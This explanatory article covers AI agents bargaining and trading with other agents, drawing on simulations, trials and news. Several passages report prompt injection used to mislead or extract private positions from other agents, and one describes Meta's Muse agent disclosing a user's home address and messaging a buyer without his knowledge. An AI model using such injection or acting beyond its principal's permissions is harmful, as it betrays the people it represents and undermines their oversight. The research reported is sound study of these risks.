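# AI agents negotiating and transacting with other AI agents

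## What is a deal between two AI agents, and where do such deals happen?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks for someone. It works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and choosing the next step, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a prompt. An agent can keep working while its user does something else. Companies now offer agents that search shops, fill in order forms and haggle over prices, and some sellers use agents to answer their customers. If one agent acts for the buyer and another for the seller, they can agree on a price without a person bargaining on either side.

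Economists and lawyers call the person or business an agent acts for its *principal*. The *counterparty* is the other side of the deal, here a second agent and its principal. A market where agents act for both buyers and sellers is a *two-sided agent market*.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman wants a second-hand desk chair and will pay up to $70. A man has one and will take $40 or more. Each gives an AI agent their price limit and some details about the chair, and leaves the rest to the agents.

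The buyer's agent starts by searching a marketplace, a search engine or a directory of other agents, and whoever runs that service decides which sellers come up first. The seller's agent has already posted a listing. The buyer's agent asks whether the chair's height adjusts and whether the fabric has stains. The seller's agent answers from what its principal told it, and may ask how soon the buyer needs the chair and how much she wants to spend. The seller's agent then offers the chair for $65. The buyer's agent counters with $42, the seller's agent comes down to $56, and they continue until one accepts the other's latest price, in this case $50.

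Acceptance is meant to commit the two principals, so a principal who wants the final say has to step in before it. The buying agent then supplies a card number or tells a digital wallet to pay, a payment company moves the money, and the selling agent confirms the sale and arranges the pickup. Payment protocols, which are shared technical rules for such purchases, help the payment company check that the buyer authorised the agent. Researchers who simulate these markets use much the same order of events. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, the customer's agent searches, negotiates and then executes the transaction.

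### How to measure who gained

The buyer's *reservation price* is the most she will pay, $70. The seller's is the least he will accept, $40. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and the range from $40 to $70 is the *bargaining range*. Each side's *surplus* is the gap between the price and its own reservation price. At $50, the seller's surplus is $10 and the buyer's is $20.

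For any price *p* in the range, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*, which always adds up to $30, so haggling over a single chair only divides that $30. At $55 they would split it evenly. At $69 the buyer would gain only $1, yet her agent would still have obeyed the instruction to spend no more than $70, so staying under a ceiling is poor evidence that an agent bargained well. If the agents fail to agree, the whole $30 is lost. If the seller had wanted at least $80, there would be no bargaining range, and the right result would be no deal.

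Principals will not always supply such exact figures, and then their agents have to estimate. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show how this can prevent a trade. The seller's agent may guess what the chair is worth to the buyer from her past purchases and from data on other people, while the buyer's agent relies on what she has told it in private. Suppose both agents follow the same fair rule, an equal split of the surplus, and both know the chair is worth $40 to the seller. If the selling agent estimates her value at $90, it will ask for $65. If the buying agent estimates it at $70, it will pay no more than $55. They do not trade, even though the chair is worth $30 more to her than to him. Proof that the selling agent followed the rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the estimate, and in Xie's model verification can rescue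 the trade only when it covers the point in dispute.

### What an agent on the other side changes

A shop's web page shows a price and accepts only what its form has fields for. A human seller can bargain, but may take hours to answer and may lose patience. A selling agent can bargain like a person and answer cheaply and about as fast as the page, so a buying agent could negotiate with fifty sellers in an afternoon. But *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets where agents trade with one another, points out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible and guardrails have to be in place beforehand.

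Conversation also exposes private information. In the chair deal, neither side knows the other's reservation price at the start, and each principal would like to keep its own private. If the selling agent learns of the buyer's $70 limit, it can refuse to go below $69. A field experiment on ordinary customers, cited by Xie, gives some idea of what such knowledge is worth. Dubé and Misra estimated in 2023 that tailoring prices to individual customers raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of the consumers got a lower price. That firm had to infer what customers would pay from data about them, whereas a selling agent can ask the buying agent, which may answer.

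A language model reads both its principal's instructions and the counterparty's messages as text, and it can mistake one for the other. *Prompt injection* is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A web page can carry planted text, but a counterparty's agent can also change its wording after every reply. Ordinary persuasion can be enough to get an agent to act against its principal's interests. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent running a shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). An agent could try the same thing on hundreds of other agents.

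### The economists' case for two-sided agent markets

Using agents on both sides is worth these risks only if it brings a large gain. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gain comes from reducing the work of communicating. In its example, a woman might do better with a new tax preparer but hesitates to switch because she would have to explain her finances all over again. Businesses have tried to reduce this kind of work with online forms and voicemail menus, but these often just move it onto the customer. An assistant agent that already knew her finances could explain them to many preparers with very little effort. She would then have more firms to choose from, and the firms would have to compete for her.

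The argument depends on the business having an agent too. An assistant that clicks through a website can express only what the site's forms allow, and a caterer with a basic contact form will still have a person follow up on an unusual request. When both sides have agents, the exchange is what the paper calls *unscripted*, meaning either side can ask or propose anything it can put into words.

Unscripted agents would weaken middlemen such as Amazon and Expedia, which earn referral fees partly by forcing buyers and sellers into one standard format, because these agents would have less need of that format. Economists at Microsoft Research do not expect platforms to vanish, since platforms also help buyers find sellers, vet them and settle disputes. They do expect platforms to compete harder, because an agent can easily switch from one to another.

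Even when two agents can talk to each other, the exchange may not be *unrestricted*, because the companies that supply them may forbid it. The paper calls this outcome "agentic walled gardens". These would resemble today's app stores, with a few large firms running closed markets, screening out fraudulent agents, perhaps insuring against mistakes, and keeping a good share of the profit. The alternative is an open "web of agents" where any agent can deal with any other, which would be better for competition but needs common standards and some way to establish trust. The paper considers some form of paid ranking very likely in a walled garden, in which case the search step in the chair purchase would favour sellers who pay for their place.

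This is all argument, without data from a working agent market. The Microsoft economists also name their own employer's assistant, Copilot, among those well placed to become a walled garden. Theory cannot establish whether agents will make good use of easier communication. It helps the woman with the tax return only if her agent contacts many firms, compares their replies and holds out for the better offer. An agent that accepted the first tolerable reply would lose most of the promised gain.

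### The operating envelope

Principals can limit what their agents do. Xie mentions that a buyer might set a spending cap and a minimum estimated surplus, while a seller might limit discounts or the use of particular data. The *operating envelope* is the full set of stated limits within which an agent may act alone. For the chair, it might allow the agent to buy one desk chair for up to $70 from a seller within ten miles, without giving out the buyer's home address.

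The limits a buyer sets for her agent should include the kind of counterparty, because a $70 purchase carries different risks depending on who is selling. At a known shop with a listed price, her main risk is a poor purchase at a price that anyone can see. When her agent negotiates with another agent, it may reveal the most she would pay, and the other agent's messages may steer its decisions. She could sensibly let her agent buy from the shop on its own but ask to see any price it has negotiated with another agent.

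A limit on money leaves much of what an agent does in a deal uncontrolled, as a sale in Toronto in September 2026 shows. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Muse, a personal agent made by Meta, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer turned up late at night, all without Robb's knowledge. The price was not the problem. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), written while Meta was still investigating, says it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or had acted on permission that Robb had already given. In its launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that the agent checks with its user before sensitive actions,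 such as sending an email or making a purchase. Its examples do not include accepting a stranger's offer or giving out an address.

Limits on which counterparties an agent may deal with also work only if the agent can tell what it is dealing with. A group of large banks has proposed as a first principle that everyone in a transaction should know when an AI agent is involved and for whom it acts. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, tested this with his own tool for looking up British rubbish-collection dates, which offers an ordinary website and two interfaces for software, one of them built specially for agents. A friend's Muse used the website, moved around it as a person would and did not identify itself as an agent. This was a single informal trial, but it fits Amazon's public reason for blocking Muse, its lack of transparency.

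### What exists in late 2026

Most of what is called agent commerce still has an agent on only one side. In May 2025 Rothschild and colleagues observed that few publicly available agents could deal with each other, and that an assistant clicking through a shop's website gives only the illusion of two agents at work. The best-known consumer agents of autumn 2026 still work largely this way. Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September, opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates for its user. Instinct, an invitation-only assistant that people text or call, comes from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco company, according to Zeeb's *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*. The newsletter Fintech Brain Food describes how Instinct booked a family's Sunday lunch through the awkward web form of a pub that had no agent.

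Large retailers are each deciding whether to admit AI shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that an agent can put groceries in a cart and pay for them if the retailer allows it. Both sides use software in these purchases, but the retailer's cart and checkout software does not negotiate.

Supplier negotiation comes closer to a deal between two agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes AI negotiators at Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone, which handle more supplier deals than a human team could and agree on binding terms. In that account, though, only the buying company has an agent, and it bargains with a person at the supplier.

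Facebook Marketplace could host a deal between two agents. Meta (2026) announced in March that its AI could answer buyers' inquiries for sellers there, and since September Muse has been able to negotiate for its users. The site would then be a walled garden of the kind the Microsoft economists described. Robb's buyer, however, was human. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, predicts that the deeper change will come when consumers' agents deal directly with sellers' agents. Speakers at a San Francisco conference on AI and finance in late September were enthusiastic about personal agents but accepted that handing financial decisions to AI was still in its early days, according to Renbarger (2026), in *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*.

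The clear cases of deals with AI agents on both sides come from research. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries. Agents instructed to be warm did consistently better than ruthless ones. Opponents routinely walked away from one agent told to care only about winning, which left it with no surplus from those negotiations. Another strong performer used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. Agents also traded real goods, on a far smaller scale, in Project Deal, a trial among employees of the AI company Anthropic.

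## Do markets run by agents find people good deals?

In October 2025 a Microsoft team that included most of the economists who had made the case for two-sided agent markets released *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market for testing whether buying agents shop well enough to deliver the promised gain. The agents chose well when a search service gave them a few suitable sellers, and worse when it gave them a long list. All of them had exact instructions about what their customers wanted, which agents in ordinary use will often lack. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a trial in which agents traded real books for real people, found that not knowing enough about what people wanted hurt results more than poor trading did.

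### The simulated market

Microsoft's market has a larger version with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a smaller one with 33 customers and 99 businesses. Each customer and each business has its own AI agent. The researchers invented all the data, so they could work out the best deal available to each customer and compare it with the deal the agent made. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and home improvement contractors in the other.

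Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as free parking or, for a contractor, a crew that has passed background checks. One sample customer asks for a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The team generated an average of three businesses for each customer. These sell the items the customer wants along with unrelated ones, at prices that vary by business, and only some have the right amenities. So the customer's agent has to find the few restaurants among 300 that sell what the customer wants, then work out which of them have the right amenities.

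The agents can search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and collect new messages. Only a business's agent can send an order proposal, and only a customer's agent can search or pay, so restaurants have to wait for enquiries. In a typical purchase, the customer's agent searches for flautas and gets back the names and descriptions of some restaurants. It asks a few of them about prices and live music. Each restaurant's agent answers from its own records, perhaps with an order proposal, and the customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. The proposal lists items, quantities and prices but has no field for amenities, so an agent that pays without asking about live music may choose a restaurant that doesn't have it.

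No person steps in. Any agent may contact any other, so the market is open rather than a walled garden. The restaurants in these tests described themselves honestly. In separate tests, some made false claims or planted instructions in their descriptions, and several models were misled.

The team ran the market on models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. It also tried three smaller models that anyone can download, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. It reported the average of five runs of each experiment.

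### Putting a number on a good deal

To score a purchase, the team used a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and the business has every amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met, set at twice the average price of the items. An order with an average price of $20 is therefore worth $40 to the customer. If her agent pays $18 and the restaurant meets every requirement, her utility is $22. If the restaurant lacks the live music she asked for, fit is 0 and her utility is −$18. If her agent buys nothing, her utility is zero.

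When the order fits, utility is the buyer's surplus, as in the chair example. The study's main measure, *consumer welfare*, is the sum of utility over all customers. It leaves out what the restaurants earn, so a lower price raises it even though, as with the chair, the total gain from the trade stays the same.

Under this formula, a wrong order lowers the score far more than a high price does. Paying $22 instead of $18 costs the customer $4, while missing one amenity, such as music, costs her $40, turning a gain of $22 into a loss of $18. An agent could score well in this market without bargaining at all, as long as it always asked about the amenities the customer wanted. Real customers are usually more forgiving and would get some pleasure from the food even without the music.

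The choice to set value at twice the average price also matters, because an error rate that is tolerable when customers value a purchase far above its price can eliminate the benefit when they value it only a little above. Suppose an agent pays $18 every time and gets the order wrong one time in four. If the meal is worth $40 to the customer, she gains $22 three times and loses $18 once, an average gain of $12 per order. If it is worth only $24 to her, she gains $6 three times and loses $18 once, an average gain of zero.

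### How close the agents came to the best deal

The team compared the agents with four benchmarks, each a rule that a computer can apply directly to the data without agents or conversation. As an example, suppose three restaurants sell the $20 order. Restaurant A charges $18 and has no live music. B charges $20, C charges $22, and both have live music.

| Rule | What the rule takes into account | Choice | Customer's utility |
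|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by menu | items | A, B or C | about $7 on average |
| Cheapest, by menu | items and prices | A | −$18 |
| Random, full match | items and amenities | B or C | $19 on average |
| Best possible | items, amenities and prices | B | $20 |

For another customer, the cheapest restaurant might happen to have the music, so the second rule would find the best deal. Over many customers, though, agents following the rules that ignore amenities will keep paying for meals that are worth nothing to the customer.

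With ordinary keyword search, a customer's agent writes its own query and gets back pages of ten businesses, matched on what they sell. All six commercial models beat the first two rules, but *Magentic Marketplace* does not report that they beat the third, which picks at random among the restaurants that meet every requirement. That rule was hard to beat, presumably because it never pays for a wrong order and the agents sometimes did. Microsoft's own web summary of the paper, however, describes GPT-5 as nearly optimal even with keyword search.

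The team then removed the difficulty of searching in a condition it calls perfect search. Each agent started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, and only had to ask about details and choose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result and beat all three of the other rules. The web summary instead lists Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as nearly reaching the optimum, so only GPT-4.1 is on both lists. Either way, several models from 2025 could learn from another agent what a listing left out and use the answer to make a good choice. This gives a little direct support to the economists' claim that agents on both sides would make information easier to get.

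This is weaker support than it looks. The economists expected agents to help people by searching further and asking more questions, but these agents did best when perfect search left them little searching to do.

The benchmarks also leave out the comparison a shopper would care about most, which is with a person who has a phone and ten minutes, or an agent that browses the restaurants' ordinary websites. Many real restaurants list their prices and parking online, where a person can find both without asking anybody. The simulation can show how far the agents fell short of an ideal, but not whether customers would have done better by ordering dinner themselves.

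The small models gave mixed results. gpt-oss-20b beat the larger GPT-4o in the restaurant market with both kinds of search. The smallest Qwen3 model came close to GPT-4o in the contractor market with perfect search. As a group, though, the small models did notably worse with keyword search, which also returned irrelevant businesses. The larger Qwen3 model did badly throughout. The researchers read seven of its attempts and found that it sometimes stopped before paying, sometimes criticised its own mistaken action while carrying it out, and sometimes bought from business after business with no apparent criterion, which would leave a real customer paying for the extra orders.

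### More choice, worse deals

Consumer welfare fell for every model when the agents had more listings to choose from, even though much of a shopping agent's appeal is that it can read a hundred listings without getting tired. The team kept the keyword search and raised the number of results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market. Welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, the least affected model, by 44% for GPT-5 and by 65.4% for Sonnet 4.

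The table gives approximate dollar totals for all 100 customers, from Microsoft's summary. The best possible total was about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | about 40 |
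| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

The figure of 1,100 for GPT-5 comes from the summary's chart and agrees with the paper's 44%, although the summary's text gives 1,400. The researchers stress that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that makes the model reason little before it acts. It might have lost less with more reasoning.

With Sonnet 4, average utility per customer fell from about $18 to about $6. At the prices in the worked example, a drop of that size would result if about 30 more customers in every 100 paid for an order that didn't meet their needs, or if more than half of all customers ended up with no order. The real cause was probably a mix of the two.

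The researchers suggest two possible reasons why a longer list hurts. An agent with a long list starts more conversations with businesses that do not suit its customer. These conversations add text to the model's *context window*, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time, and make the useful parts harder to pick out. They also make it more likely that the first proposals to arrive will be poor, which matters because the models have a strong *first-proposal bias*, a tendency to accept the offer that arrives first.

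This account fits Gemini 2.5 Flash reasonably well. It was the only model that kept contacting more businesses as the list grew, and with over a hundred messages per customer it lost about a fifth of its welfare. But the account cannot explain the worst result, Sonnet 4's loss of two-thirds of its welfare, because the number of messages Sonnet 4 sent hardly changed as the list grew. According to the web summary, it often wrote to businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted, so it seems to have gone wrong earlier, when choosing whom to contact. The paper similarly suggests that GPT-4.1 is better at guessing from a list which businesses are worth a message, while extra results only confuse Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. These are all conjectures, and the researchers say the effect may come partly from their market's design and might not appear in agent markets generally.

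GPT-5 earned about $2,000 out of a possible $2,200 when it saw only three results, so the first three must usually have included a restaurant close to the best. The other 97 could add at most about $2 per customer, and each was another chance to make a mistake. The experiment therefore mainly measured how well the agents ignored bad options, and showed little about whether they could profit from good ones. If the best restaurant were fortieth on the list, as could easily happen in a walled garden that sold its top places, an agent that saw only three results would never find it. A longer list might then help even a rather confused agent.

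The practical remedy is probably a standard form. If every restaurant published its menu, prices and amenities in the same format, a few lines of conventional code could rule out the unsuitable ones before the language model read anything, giving the agent something like perfect search. The economists hoped agents would make such forms unnecessary, but free-form conversation seems best suited to questions that a form doesn't cover, and a sensible market would probably use a form for the rest.

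### Sellers who know more than buyers

Microsoft's market was also static. Neither side had to learn from earlier purchases, and no restaurant changed its behaviour after losing a customer. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.1, which is newer than any model Microsoft tested, in a repeated market. It is a different kind of market, where the sellers are experts who know more than their customers, as a mechanic knows more than a driver about what is wrong with the car. Customers who expect to be cheated or overcharged can stay out of the market.

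At first, prices were so high that almost no customers took part. Competition then pushed prices down, and nearly all customers took part from the fourth round onwards. The combined income of both sides settled at about $15 a round, a little over 60% of the possible $24.

Reputation is the usual remedy for this kind of market, since sellers who expect to be remembered have a reason to behave well. In this study, however, adding reputation lowered total income to $9.75 a round, mainly because customers gained much less. Reputation did help customers in some other versions of the market. Repeated play also raised total income well above what the agents managed in a single round, but in the basic version sellers took most of the improvement. Microsoft measured consumer welfare, while this study measured total income, which can be high even when customers would have done about as well by not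 trading.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) simulates another situation that Microsoft's fixed market left out, in which sellers adapt to buyers' assistants and some shoppers have no assistant.

### When the agent does not know what its principal wants

In all of these simulations, the agent is told everything its customer wants. The customer in Microsoft's market wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and her agent receives the full list along with the average price. Real people leave things out, often because they don't realize they care about something until they see an option that gets it wrong.

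Suppose a customer forgets to tell her agent that she needs a step-free entrance. The agent finds a restaurant that meets everything on her list for $18, and the simulation's formula would record a utility of $22. If there are three steps at the door, her actual utility is −$18. The agent searched and bargained without mistakes, and a better negotiator would only have lowered the price of a meal she couldn't use.

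Anthropic's 2026 trial tried to measure this second kind of loss. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away and talked for about five minutes with Claude, the company's AI model, about what they like to read. An agent running on Claude then traded for each employee on an open trading floor, where it promoted books, haggled and struck deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

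To find out how well the agents understood their principals, Anthropic had each participant rank 10 books by interest and compared that ranking with the agent's. For any two books, the agents agreed with their principals about which ranked higher 61% of the time. Random rankings would agree 50% of the time on average.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is only 22% of the way from guessing to perfect knowledge. For any one person, it is weak evidence that the agent understood anything, since about a quarter of random rankings would match 27 or more of the 45 pairs. Only the average over many people can show that the chats gave the agents information.

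The percentage also doesn't show which pairs the agent got wrong, which is what matters to a trader. An agent that put a reader's four favourite books in the right order at the top, and the other six in exactly reverse order, would agree with her on 30 pairs, or 67%, and would still know which books to seek. An agent that ranked the books correctly except for putting her favourite last would agree with her on 36 pairs, or 80%, but would readily trade that favourite away.

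Small errors of this sort add up quickly when two agents have to agree. Say that Ana and Ben would each be happier with the other's book. The swap happens only if both agents see this. If each agent has a 61% chance of ranking the two books as its principal would, and the errors are independent, both will be right only 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. If Ana and Ben each preferred to keep their own book, both agents would be wrong about 15% of the time and would make a swap that neither person wanted. These figures are rough because some pairs of books are much easier to rank than others, and an agent in a busy market can try somebody else when one swap falls through.

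It is hard to tell from a disappointing swap whether the agent traded badly or was after the wrong book. The participants' own rankings help separate the two by showing how good the trades were given what the agent knew, and how much better they could have been if it had known everything. Anthropic found that its agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. When it reran the trading floors with different models and instructions, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

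The setting was very friendly. The company was testing its own product on its own staff, and the stakes were a second-hand book. Trading skill might well matter more in a market with real money and adversaries. Missing information seems less likely to lose importance, because a seller with an incentive to mislead could exploit whatever the buyer's agent did not know.

An agent may also understand a person's tastes but lack a fact that matters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the forerunner of the book exchange, the interviews lasted less than ten minutes and the agents could not consult their principals once trading began. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase matched his tastes, so a ranking of ten snowboards would not have exposed the problem.

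The obvious solution is for the agent to ask the customer what she needs. In the restaurant example, a 10% chance that an unmentioned need will make the $40 meal worthless is an expected loss of $4, as much as the difference between an $18 restaurant and a $22 one. She could answer a question about stairs in a few seconds. But an agent could ask about dozens of things, and if she had to answer every question, the agent would save her little effort. It should ask when the chance that the answer changes the decision, multiplied by the harm from a wrong decision, outweighs the nuisance of being asked. But estimating that chance requires some of the knowledge about the customer that the agent lacks.

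Or the agent could already know the answers, as the assistant in the economists' tax example does. A personal assistant that had read her email for years would do far better than one that had only chatted with her for five minutes, and it would know about the snowboard. It would also know her salary and how urgently she needed the purchase, and a selling agent could try to get it to reveal both.

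## Why do buying agents take the first offer?

An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants can still make a poor purchase if it pays before other offers arrive. In Microsoft's simulated market, buying agents paid for the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Being first can help a seller in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the woman who wants a desk chair lets her agent deal with five sellers. If the agent favours the chair at the top of the search results, it has a *list-position bias*. If it writes to all five sellers and pays whichever answers first, it has a *first-proposal bias*. If it waits for every answer but pays more because the first seller opened at $85 instead of $65, that is *anchoring*, the effect of an opening price on the final one. Shuffling the search results would remove list-position bias but not the other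 two.

### The top of the list

*Magentic Marketplace* tested the effect of list position by giving agents three identical businesses and changing only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The smallest Qwen3 model picked the last business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors, compared with 33.3% for an even split.

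Agents that shop from a web page behave differently. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four, and asked each model to choose one that would suit a typical person. Over nearly 4,000 choices per model, they randomly shuffled the products' positions and varied prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of each.

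All three models favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. By these estimates, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time, three times as often as chance. A seller who moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price and still sell as much to Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini. The preference persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, and when they told the models to ignore position.

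GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. Microsoft's agents had exact requirements and could question the businesses. The agents in the mock shop had a vague request, saw the page once and chose among eight products with different strengths, so position could more easily affect their choice. Microsoft's test also seems to have been small, so it could easily have missed a moderate preference.

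Later studies that vary only position mostly find weak effects. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models choosing from a randomly ordered list had little position bias, and less than people had. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that position lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 points in one test but changed Gemini 3 Pro's by only a point or two.

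Real shops do not order their products at random, though. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation shopping sites and ran the same tasks with the sites' sales tactics switched on or off. With all the tactics off, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting bought the best product every time in the general shop. Sponsored placement alone cut that to 63.3%. In a separate test, the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48, so the high position affected how they judged the product as well as whether they looked at it.

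The order of qualities in the customer's request also affected what the agent bought. When a user asked for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, without ranking the two, in 86 of 100 runs GPT-5.6 Sol bought the laptop that was best on the quality mentioned first, among those it had inspected.

### The first proposal to arrive

Microsoft's second test concerned the order in which proposals reached the buying agent. The web summary of *Magentic Marketplace* gives these shares:

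| Model | Bought from first proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (smallest) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The headline finding is that answering first brings a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The larger Qwen3 model made no purchases.

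These ratios are less precise than they look. Every share in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per model. Sonnet 4.5's 93.3% against 6.7% would then be 14 purchases against one, and a single different choice would cut the ratio from 14 to 6.5. The bias itself is fairly clear, because even the model with the weakest bias took the first of three proposals nine times in 15, and an agent choosing at random would do so at least that often only about 3% of the time.

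The bias could have harmed customers only if the competing offers differed. If all three proposals had the same items at the same price, an agent that took the first lost nothing and saved some time. *Magentic Marketplace* says that the businesses in the list test were identical, but not whether the proposals in this test were. The comparison with random choice suggests that they were at least similar. In a talk on the paper, Gagan Bansal, one of the researchers, summarized the finding as "Speed beats quality." The test supports only the part about speed, since support for the part about quality would require agents to pass over a clearly better later proposal.

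Still, an agent cannot know whether the other offers are better until it has seen them, and these agents had instructions to find the lowest price that met every requirement.

### What comparison is worth

Suppose the offers for a meal are spread evenly between $8 and $12. One offer costs $10 on average. The best of *n* offers costs on average 8 + 4/(*n* + 1) dollars:

| Offers compared | Average best price | Saved by the last offer |
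|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | |
| 2 | $9.33 | $0.67 |
| 3 | $9.00 | $0.33 |
| 5 | $8.67 | $0.13 |
| 10 | $8.36 | $0.04 |

Most of the gain from comparing offers comes from the first few, so an agent has little reason to ask fifty restaurants about a $10 meal. The savings grow with the price. If quotes for a kitchen repair ran from $1,600 to $2,400, taking the best of three would save $200 on average over taking the first. Comparing offers is worth even more when some of them lack something the customer needs.

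Waiting can also hurt the customer, who may be hungry or may lose the chair to another buyer. The standard rule, which *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) applies to shoppers comparing prices, is to stop once the expected saving from one more quote is no greater than the cost of getting it. If the best offer so far is *p* dollars, the next one beats it with probability (*p* − 8)/4, and when it does, the average saving is (*p* − 8)/2. The expected saving is therefore (*p* − 8)²/8. An agent with a $10 offer can expect to save 50 cents by getting one more quote, and one with a $9 offer about 12 cents.

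This gives the agent a cutoff price. If each extra quote costs the customer 50 cents in delay, the agent should take any offer of $10 or less, so it will accept the first offer half the time. If a quote costs 12.5 cents, it should wait for an offer of $9 or less, which takes four quotes on average. *BEACON* (2025), restating a result by the economist Martin Weitzman, notes that the cutoff depends only on the spread of offers and the cost of searching, not on how many offers have already come in.

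So taking the first offer is often right. It is right when the price is fixed everywhere, when the offer is below the cutoff, or when waiting would lose the buyer more than a lower price would save. Game theorists also expect early agreement in some negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, uses a first-round deal as the theoretical benchmark for buyers who make the opening offer. But in the meal example, an agent that took every first offer, even one at $12, would be right only if each extra quote cost at least $2, a fifth of the average price. Another quote is unlikely to cost that much when the selling agent answers in seconds.

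The rule also depends on early offers being a fair sample. Li and colleagues make the same point about web shops, where stopping after a few acceptable products is sensible unless the shop decides which ones come up first. In their large catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol on its high reasoning setting found the best product 90% of the time with the sales tactics off. With them on, it failed in all 50 runs, stopping on page 1 each time.

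### Why the agents do not wait

Microsoft's researchers suggest that the agents were *satisficing*, an economist's term for settling for the first option that is good enough. They also wonder whether language models have a deeper trouble with decisions spread over time. They tested neither idea, and satisficing describes what the agents did more than it explains why they did it.

Delivering all three proposals in a single message would help show why the first one wins. If it still won, the agents would have a preference for whatever they read first. If the wins evened out, they would have been failing to wait for the other offers. The even results in the list test suggest the second explanation, at least for the stronger models.

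Buying agents may take the first offer because nobody told them to collect several. Microsoft's agents had the goal of getting the lowest price, but Microsoft did not test whether an instruction to collect several offers would change what they did. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their shopping sites. When they added instructions to search broadly and check the evidence before buying, the success rate in the large catalogue rose from 0% to 13.3%. It rose to 80% when they gave the agent a written specification of the task, fixed before it began browsing, and a tool it could call before paying to justify that it had searched enough. With the tool but not the specification, the rate was 66.7%. Each figure comes from 15 runs, but the gap is wide, and the instructions alone made the agents work almost as long as the tools did. If agents' proposals work like products on a page, missing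 instructions are at most a small part of the problem.

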